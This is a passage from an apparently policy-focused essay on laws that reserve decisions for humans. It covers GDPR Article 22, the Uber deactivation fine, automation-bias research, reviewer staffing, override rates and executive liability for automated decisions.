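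Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. China's published account doesn't settle which version is right. In Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi said that the countries should coordinate to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, but that passage doesn't mention weapons. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Thorbecke called Bessent's version "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

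Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists what the two governments put in writing in September, including a regular dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents and a plan for their militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. None of these reserves a decision for humans. Both countries also declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports. The Lima statement, though limited, is therefore still the better precedent, because both governments published the same commitment about the same act.

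### How organisations get around each kind of rule

A lawmaker who wants to reserve a decision for humans can ban AI from it altogether, allow AI only to advise, or let AI do the work as long as a human signs the result. Organisations can get around all three rules in different ways.

The easiest way to get around a ban is to argue about definitions. China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons, but Breaking Defense reports that China's definition covers only weapons that have no human oversight and can't be shut off once in action. Almost no army wants such a weapon. In Illinois, a company can try to avoid the ban on AI therapy by calling its chatbot a wellness coach or a companion instead of a therapist. Bans work better when they describe what the system does, such as selecting a human target or treating a diagnosed illness, because a new label doesn't change that.

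Rules that allow AI only to advise fail when an employer pressures staff to follow the advice. STAT reported in 2023 that NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length its algorithm predicted. The company described the tool as a guide, but staff held to that target could depart from the prediction only occasionally, whatever their formal authority. A law could ban employers from setting targets for agreement with AI and require them to publish how often staff overrule it.

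Requiring a human to sign each decision is the easiest rule to satisfy without any thought. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process was a simple check on routine, low-cost care. The software matched diagnoses to approved treatments and would hardly count as AI today, but a doctor could sign an AI model's refusals just as quickly. Even conscientious reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. California's law at least requires the clinician to consider the patient's records, so a regulator could compare the number of refusals with the hours worked to see whether clinicians had time to read them.

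Organisations can also let the AI act before the reserved decision arises. If software chooses which benefit claims an officer sees, the officer decides only those, and the rest end without anyone formally deciding them. Bessent's rule has the same gap, because an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets is "involved" in the operation even if AI chose every name. A careful drafter would therefore reserve for humans the steps that determine the outcome, including deciding who gets considered and what happens if nobody acts.

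### The case against fixed lists

Any list of reserved decisions reflects what machines could do when legislators wrote it. Utah now lets AI issue some prescriptions under a state pilot, though in 2023 prescribing medicine would have looked like an obvious decision to reserve for humans. A list can also miss new kinds of decisions, such as an AI agent's choice to hire other AI agents, which nobody would have thought to include ten years ago.

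A more serious complaint is that lists can protect professions while harming the public. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the therapy law. Their members may well understand the risks best, but they also have jobs to protect. In a 2025 trial of 210 adults, Dartmouth researchers found that Therabot, a therapy chatbot, reduced symptoms of depression by an average of 51 percent. The comparison group was on a waiting list, and staff monitored the conversations, so the trial doesn't show that chatbots match human therapists. But many people with depression are still waiting for treatment, and Illinois has ruled out this kind of help for them.

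Defenders of lists reply that legislators can attach an expiry date to a list, called a sunset clause, or require a regular review. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the Act's lists of high-risk and prohibited uses need changing. Legislators can also follow the contracting doctrine and write a general standard and give the list as examples, so that officials can deal with a new case before the next review.

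A rule that reserves a decision for humans lapses under a sunset clause unless the legislature votes to renew it, and AI may then take over the decision. If the rule has a review clause instead, it stays in force until the legislature votes to remove it. As a sunset date approached, AI companies would have good reason to lobby to delay the vote, and the public would struggle to win a renewal if its influence over the legislature had weakened by then.

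An expiry date suits a rule like Illinois's ban on AI therapy, because better evidence could arrive within a few years and an outdated ban would harm patients. It would be reckless for a rule that requires human control over nuclear weapons. A more accurate warning system would not weaken the case for having a person who can refuse to launch, and a legislature that failed to renew the rule in time might not get another chance.

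## Giving people a right to a human decision or review

No legislature will list every decision worth reserving for humans. For the decisions it leaves out, it can give the people affected a right to have a human decide, to have a human review the decision, or at least to learn how the software reached it. The best-known right of this kind is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those made about a person without meaningful human involvement.

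### A refused loan, step by step

Suppose a bank's website refuses a woman in Lyon a €10,000 loan less than a minute after she applies. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, sets out the conditions for Article 22 to protect her.

The right applies only if there has been a decision. The bank's refusal is plainly a decision, but the bank may have relied on a credit bureau's score, and the bureau will argue that it only supplied a number. SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, made that argument after a lender turned down an applicant because of its score. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling closed a gap, because a bank can't explain a formula it has never seen, and on SCHUFA's reading the bureau wouldn't have had to explain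 its formula to the applicant either.

The decision must also be solely automated. In 2017, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a group of national regulators, wrote that human involvement must be more than "a token review". If a clerk confirmed the refusal without opening the woman's file, Article 22 would still apply to the bank. If the clerk read her bank statements and could have approved the loan, it probably wouldn't. The SCHUFA ruling might still apply to the bureau, though, if its score had largely determined the decision.

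The decision's effects must be legal or "similarly significant". Losing a public benefit is a legal effect. Nobody has a legal right to a loan, so refusing one has to qualify under the second, vaguer category, but the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Even then, the bank may let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has given explicit consent. A bank would probably rely on the contract. Regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly in their guidelines, so the bank's claim is weak if a less intrusive method would work just as well. Consent is also doubtful if the website offers no other way to apply.

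If the bank relies on the contract or her consent, she can get a human to intervene, give her side and contest the refusal. She can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must put the claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

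A useful answer for the woman in Lyon would be that the lender refused her application because she missed a payment in 2024, or that it would have approved her with another €200 of monthly income. Neither answer gets her the loan, and the human reviewer may refuse her again for the same reasons.

### Where "solely" came from

The EU's 1995 data protection directive drew on France's 1978 data law, but it adopted the looser French rule for administrative and private decisions rather than the strict one for courts. Article 15 of the directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The GDPR, which took effect in 2018, kept this right and added explicit consent as another exception.

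"Solely", the key word in Article 22, comes from the weaker half of the French law. Another French provision let people know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them, even if a human had also taken part. Europe did not copy that provision as widely, so people whose cases go through both software and genuine human review have fewer rights under Article 22.

### The Uber fine

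On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings fell too low. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the accounts permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while locked out. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on solely automated decisions and had told drivers too little about these decisions. Uber has since stopped the practice and has appealed, but no court has yet given a final ruling.

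The case began when 171 French drivers complained to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Ligue complained to the French regulator, which passed the case to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, traces two earlier Dutch fines, in 2023 and 2024, to the same drivers. The latest fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's 2025 turnover, a little under half the legal maximum. The Dutch regulator has not published how many drivers lost their accounts or how much of the fine is for each violation.

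Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. Uber could therefore have kept its fraud detection, ratings and even deactivations if a person had reviewed each warning before the company imposed a penalty.

An earlier case in the Dutch courts suggests that a human reviewer needs to hear the worker's side and have enough information and authority to change the outcome. Four Uber drivers challenged their deactivations, and for three of them the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that nobody had heard the drivers' side and that Uber had not shown that its reviewers had that information and authority.

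The fine is large enough for other companies to notice, but it came four years after the conduct ended and doesn't repay drivers' lost income. Drivers know when an app locks them out, but job applicants often can't tell whether a person or a program rejected them, so few will complain. European regulators plan a joint action on recruitment for 2027, which could reach employers that no applicant has reported.

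### A ban, a permission and an opt-out

Britain inherited Article 22, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which let organisations automate most significant decisions as long as they provide safeguards. California's privacy regulator has written rules that let people opt out of some automated decisions in advance.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | California |
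|---|---|---|---|
| In force | May 2018 | 5 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| May software decide alone? | No, unless a contract, a law or explicit consent allows it | Yes, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity | Yes, after notice |
| What can the person do? | Get human intervention, comment and contest, if the exception is contract or consent | Learn of the decision, comment, get human intervention and contest | Opt out beforehand, or appeal to a human if the business offers that instead |
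| Who must comply? | Companies and public bodies | Companies and public bodies | For-profit businesses above certain thresholds |

Exceptions weaken California's opt-out. A business doesn't have to offer it if people can appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. Employers can also refuse an opt-out for some hiring and work-allocation tools if the tools work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate. The state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold, so these rules might not have protected the woman in Lyon if she had lived in Los Angeles. But California defines human involvement more exactly than the GDPR does. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. In Britain, ministers can redefine meaningful human involvement by regulation, so a future government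 could loosen the test without a new act of Parliament.

Whether the law requires human review by default or only on request matters for human influence because it determines how many people an institution still needs. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applicants a year and a proper review takes an hour. If the law requires a human in every refusal, the lender needs about 60 reviewers. If it requires one only when someone objects, and one applicant in a hundred does, a single employee can handle all the reviews. That employee will have trouble judging what normal lending looks like, and the lender will have nobody else who knows how to do the work.

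EU rules may be closer to Britain's in practice than they appear in the table, because an EU lender that can rely on the contract exception also needs reviewers only for people who object.

### Newer European rights

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for people who get work through apps. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, and the directive has no exception for contracts or consent. This reserves for humans a kind of decision that Uber's software used to make. Workers can also demand an explanation of decisions that software made or supported, and the platform has two weeks to answer a request for review. The staff who oversee the systems must have authority to override their decisions, and the platform may not punish staff for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so it is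 too early to say how platforms will respond.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. It covers decisions that a human made with AI's help, which Article 22 mostly doesn't. If the clerk in Lyon had read the file and then followed the score, Article 86 would entitle the applicant to learn what part the AI had played, but not to a new decision. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the delay to the Act's impact assessments also applies to its other obligations for hiring and credit-scoring systems. People therefore probably can't rely on Article 86 for those systems before December 2027.

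### The fight over one word in Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The Commission expected the whole package to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It wanted to change Article 22 to give companies legal certainty about when an automated decision counts as necessary for a contract.

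The current article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with listed exceptions. Under the Commission's version, software could make such decisions alone, but only in the same three cases. Lawyers could dispute whether that turns a ban into a permission. The more important change is that a decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, the woman in Lyon can argue that the bank didn't need to automate because a loan officer could have assessed her just as well. Under the Commission's text that argument would fail, and it is hard to see what "necessary" would still rule out.

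AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission is abandoning a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to past cases in a study for the European Trade Union Institute. They concluded that Uber would have had a stronger defence against the deactivated drivers, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with them even though people could have done the work.

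The same study, as Turki describes it, finds that a Commission proposal could make it harder for workers to get evidence. Six Uber drivers had used their GDPR right of access to get data about how the app matched, priced and rated them. The proposal would let companies refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection, and an employer could claim that any worker gathering evidence for a dispute had such a purpose.

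The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have partly reversed the proposed changes. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The Council of the EU's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the compromise kept "the prohibition with limited exemptions". The compromise moved the point about contracts into recital 38, part of the preamble. Recitals guide judges but do not bind them as articles do, so companies could use the point to support their arguments but would not gain a new rule.

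The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, follows that plan. Recital 38 explains that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also make it, and that it should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The May text also narrows the grounds for refusing access requests, because the company would have to demonstrate abusive intent. One of its examples of abuse is a request meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", and an employer facing a lawsuit might well try to use that example to refuse a request.

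As supporters of more automation complain, the Council's version of the article differs little from the current one. But a judge who follows the recital could still widen the contract exception a good deal.

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament's position in February. Parliament still has to settle more than 1,000 amendments to the data protection and online privacy provisions, which the Austrian privacy group noyb covers in *Ranking*. Talks between the institutions can start only after Parliament agrees on its position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until those talks finish and the changes take effect, the 2018 wording of Article 22 remains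 the law.

### Is a human decision what people are owed?

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: that humans are more accurate overall, that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that the state should treat each case individually, and that machine decisions have harmful side effects. Huq finds that none of them supports a general right. A well-designed model may make fewer mistakes than an official, and an official's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. A credit score is calibrated, in the statistical sense, if about 20 percent of the people it gives a 20 percent chance of defaulting do default.

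This argument is persuasive for many individual decisions. Someone wrongly refused a loan mostly wants the loan, and a human reviewer who takes longer and makes the same mistake doesn't help. But calibration is measured across many people, so even a perfectly calibrated score can be wrong about an individual. A woman whose missed payment was the bank's own error, for example, needs a way to report that error.

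In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that American policy has concentrated on auditing whole systems and neglected the individual who wants to challenge a result. They defend a right to challenge decisions through a set procedure, whether or not a human made them, and draw on existing procedures to show that lawmakers have to design this one in some detail. If the law sets no deadline, requires no reasons and provides no outside body to turn to, the company gets to write the rules for complaints against itself. Urban chaired the board of California's privacy regulator when it adopted its rules on automated decisions, which include an appeal to a human as an alternative to the opt-out.

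Huq's proposal and theirs can coexist, since a regulator can test the model while applicants dispute the facts, but they compete for money and attention. If a lender can afford either better testing or more reviewers, testing may well prevent more wrong denials. Neither proposal was meant to preserve collective human influence, however. The gradual disempowerment argument gives a reason to keep human decisions even when they are no better for the applicant, which is that everyone else benefits from having people who can refuse and who know how to do the work.

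### Rights used one person at a time

A right that individuals have to invoke is a poor way to keep such people in place. An applicant who wins a challenge gets a new decision, but the threshold that excluded her usually stays the same for the next applicant. Those who complain also tend to have time, confidence and some knowledge of the law. The bank can also cite its appeals procedure as proof that humans remain in charge.

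There are exceptions. One refused applicant's case established that Article 22 can apply to credit scoring in general. The French drivers complained together, through an organisation that knew how, and obtained a ruling about a practice. But people turned down by the same bank, unlike drivers for the same company, have no way to find one another.

Lawmakers can make up for some of this by giving rights to groups. The GDPR already lets non-profit organisations complain on people's behalf. The Platform Work Directive gives workers' representatives information about the systems and a role in evaluating their effects at least every two years. A law could also require companies to publish how many people ask for review and how often reviewers change the result. Regulators could use these figures to decide where to investigate, since a reversal rate near zero might mean either that the software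 is excellent or that reviewers aren't checking its decisions properly.

A bolder rule would have staff decide one in twenty cases, chosen at random, without seeing the software's answer. These decisions wouldn't depend on anyone complaining, the staff would stay in practice, and the company would learn where staff and software disagree. The applicants chosen would wait longer, and some would get a worse decision for the benefit of everyone else. That seems fair if the software is only slightly better than the staff, but it might not be in a cancer clinic.

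## Making human decision-makers effective and accountable

Reserved decisions and rights of review both put a person in the process, but neither ensures that the person does the job well. A reviewer improves accuracy only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. To preserve human influence, the reviewer must also be free to reject the AI's output, and someone with real control must be accountable for the outcome.

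### What a required human adds

Many oversight rules assume that a person with AI decides better than AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested that assumption by pooling 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23.

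The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one of the experiments, AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, compared with 55 percent for people and 69 percent for the combination. On identifying birds, the AI also scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment.

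Most of those experiments used AI that is now obsolete. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update that covers only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people or AI working alone, by 0.35. The loss is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone, and the agents may have misread some papers. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

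As AI outperforms people at more tasks, human reviewers with the final say will more often lower accuracy. A legislature that justifies human review only as a way to prevent errors will therefore find it harder to defend every year.

### Too little trust and too much

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied how experts use AI advice by having 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The AI dated from 2019, but it agreed with a panel of five specialists more closely than 78 percent of the radiologists did.

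Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. It helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and hurt when the prediction was uncertain. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both came from the same image, so a shadow that misled both could count twice. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best system would give most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. If missing a disease were considered harmful enough, people would take part in about half the cases. Under most review rules, a person instead sees the AI's answer and is asked to approve it.

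Automation bias is the opposite mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides it into errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions for reading mammograms, supposedly from a new AI. Inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the results don't predict how often doctors err with a real product.

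Teaching people about AI may not be enough to make them catch its mistakes. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave advice from a language model to 44 doctors who had been trained in AI. Those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73 percent on diagnosis, compared with 85 percent for the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. A form that lets staff approve an AI's recommendation with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it encourages the same behaviour.

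Evidence from real workplaces is less alarming. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and the first field trial, with 1,891 cases, found no effect on its main outcomes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, found no detectable trace of the chatbot's output in doctors' notes. But a judge who ignores a score isn't necessarily exercising good judgement, because ignoring a reliable score can do as much harm as following a bad one.

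### The staffing arithmetic

Reviewers can't check a case without time to read it, whatever their habits. This table shows how many reviewers an institution would need to check 10,000 decisions a day if each spent six hours a day reviewing.

| Time per decision | Hours of review a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 2,000 | About 333 |
| 4 minutes | 667 | About 111 |
| 2.8 minutes, the radiologists' average in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment | 467 | About 78 |
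| 1.2 seconds | 3.3 | 1 |

The last figure is Cigna's average for bulk denials, according to the internal documents that ProPublica reviewed. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At 12 minutes each, those claims would have taken about 12 years of full-time work. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds. The four-minute figure was Cigna's target for a different task, approving expensive care in advance. Debby Day, a former medical director, recalled in a ProPublica story that colleagues complained they couldn't do those cases well in four minutes.

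Cigna called the original report "riddled with factual errors". It said that the process, PxDx, covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, takes place after treatment and automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks. It added that medical directors review the claims whose billing codes don't match. These are fair points about the harm to patients, but they don't explain what a doctor could review in 1.2 seconds. If the code alone determines the outcome, the people who wrote the list of approved codes made the decision, and the doctor's signature adds no further review.

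Patients sued, and Cigna argued that its doctors did make the decisions, as its insurance plans promised. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading of the plans in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), writing that they did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling is preliminary, because at that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Drozd also found that PxDx had never handled three of the six plaintiffs' claims. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied wrongdoing and denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. The two sides were still gathering evidence when they filed their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)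 in August, and the trial is scheduled for November 2027.

### Turning oversight into requirements

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both to democratic review. Few agencies have such evidence today, so applying this test strictly would stop a good deal of automation, including some that helps people.

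A legislature could still require agencies and firms to collect the evidence as they go. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives some conditions for real oversight. Reviewers should know that they may overrule the system, train on cases where it is wrong, face no career penalty for slowing the process down, and see the system's confidence and limits as they decide.

The EU's AI Act covers part of this. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), Article 14 requires high-risk systems to let people understand, monitor, override and stop them, and Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign someone to oversee them. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, both duties are delayed until December 2027.

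| Requirement | A version that regulators could check | Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to overrule | No targets for agreeing with the AI and no penalty for overruling it | The overseer must have authority and be able to reverse the output; no ban on targets |
| Access to evidence | The reviewer gets the original file as well as the AI's summary | The overseer must be able to interpret the output; no explicit right to the file |
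| Minimum time | A floor based on timed trials of careful review | None |
| Training | Practice on cases where the AI is known to be wrong | Training and awareness of automation bias; no test of either |
| Planted test cases | Fictional cases with known errors in the normal queue | None |
| Published override rates | Figures for each type of decision, alongside test results | None, though organisations must keep logs for at least six months |

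Article 14 is strictest on systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. A second person helps less if both start from the AI's match, since both can mistake the same resemblance for a true match. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but it slows each review.

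A minimum review time is also easy to fake, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. It works better as a trigger for inspection than as proof of care. If an office averages 20 seconds on files that take ten minutes to read, an inspector has reason enough to investigate.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticizes oversight research for concentrating on the person using the AI and neglecting whether the person being judged can question the result. The same criticism applies to Article 14. People still need the right to contest a decision when reviewers are better, and better reviewers make that right worth using.

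### Override rates and planted errors

An override rate is the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers change. Suppose an AI gets 200 of 10,000 decisions wrong. A careful reviewer catches 60 percent of those errors, or 120, but also wrongly overrules 1 percent of the 9,800 correct decisions, or 98. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only from 200 to 178, even though the override rate of about 2.2 percent looks like healthy scrutiny. If a better model made only 100 errors, the same reviewer would catch 60 and add 99, leaving 139 wrong decisions, more than the model would have made without review.

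The override rate alone doesn't show whether staff were right to overrule the system, and a target for it would encourage them to overrule at random. The rate is more useful for comparing periods or offices. If it collapses a month after managers set a new quota, or if one office never overrules a system that neighbouring offices overrule every day, that suggests staff have stopped checking.

Planted cases, where the tester knows the right answer, show whether reviewers were right to accept or overrule the AI. The override rate shows only how often they overruled it. Airport scanners already add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener notices. A benefits agency could do the same with fictional claimants, so that nobody loses money because of a test. It would need to plant correct outputs as well as wrong ones, to measure how often reviewers overrule correct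 ones.

Planting errors also keeps reviewers alert. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewing a very reliable AI resembles the second task because errors are rare. But planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, and its most dangerous mistakes may be ones nobody has thought to plant.

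Reviewers also need to practise without AI. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of patients in the three months before the introduction and 22 percent in the three months after. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop, but the result suggests that skills can fade within months.

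### Blame without control

Oversight rules can also harm the overseer. Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that blaming the human operator can similarly protect the technology and the company behind it.

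One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots, although automation had given them few chances to practice flying by hand at high altitude.

A later case is less clear-cut. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone and that the software had never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. They also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Vasquez was at fault, but Uber had designed her job around monitoring a system that seldom required intervention, a task people predictably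 do badly.

The same thing could happen in an office. If a law made the reviewer personally liable for every refusal, a clerk with 2,000 files a day would be liable for decisions they had no time to read, while whoever set the caseload would face no liability.

### Making a manager or a firm answer

Britain's financial regulators make named executives accountable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. When the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can punish the manager if they show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

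The case most relevant to AI involved an ordinary computer system at the bank TSB. In 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, and many customers were locked out. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, partly because he had not properly checked the supplier's assurances that it was ready. An executive who buys an AI system and trusts the vendor's accuracy figures could be in a similar position. Executives also control budgets and staffing, so one who fears a fine can hire more reviewers. In July 2025 the government proposed making the regime less burdensome, so anyone copying it would need to check the current rules.

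The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. Compensation covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a refused loan or a lost job. The directive therefore gives companies a reason to build safer AI, but not to employ people who can overrule it.

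There is some evidence that accountability improves decisions. In an experiment from 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy on a simulated flight task. Those students made fewer automation errors than students who did not have to justify either. In a 2020 evaluation by British regulators, most firms said that the Senior Managers regime had improved behaviour, but firms have an incentive to tell their regulator this.

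Liability can also push reviewers towards agreement. In 2021, Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. A reviewer who expects jurors to think that way is safer approving the AI's recommendation, even when the case file suggests that it is wrong.

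A regulator could test whether personal liability for executives mainly improves human review or mainly adds paperwork. It could introduce liability at some firms a year before others and plant the same test cases at all of them. If executives at the first firms sign more attestations than those at the others, but their reviewers catch no more of the errors, liability has added paperwork without improving review.

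## Limiting what AI systems may own, sign and control

Punishing an executive for failing to supervise an AI works only if the company has an executive. Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have registered, is considering a law that would let an AI system manage a company by itself. Other states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Denying AI personhood does not necessarily stop an AI from running a company, because the company can be the legal person while software makes all its decisions.

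### Powers an AI can use without being a person

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties. Humans have it as "natural persons" and companies have it as "juristic persons". In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel describes a person as an entity with "superpowers", such as voting, holding property and opening bank accounts. Legislators can regulate each of these powers separately, and may need to, because an AI can already exercise most of them through someone else.

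| Power | How an AI can use it today | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Owning property | A company holds the asset and follows the AI's instructions | Title in its own name |
| Making contracts | It agrees terms that bind the person or company using it | The ability to owe or be owed anything itself |
| Suing | A company sues on its advice | The right to bring its own case |
| Managing a company | The owners agree to do what it decides | Formal office, in most places |
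| Holding accounts | It controls the secret key to a digital wallet | A bank account in its own name |
| Spending on politics | A company pays for advertisements it chose | The right to vote or donate |

The law is most settled on contracts. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets two programs form a binding contract even if no human has looked at the terms.

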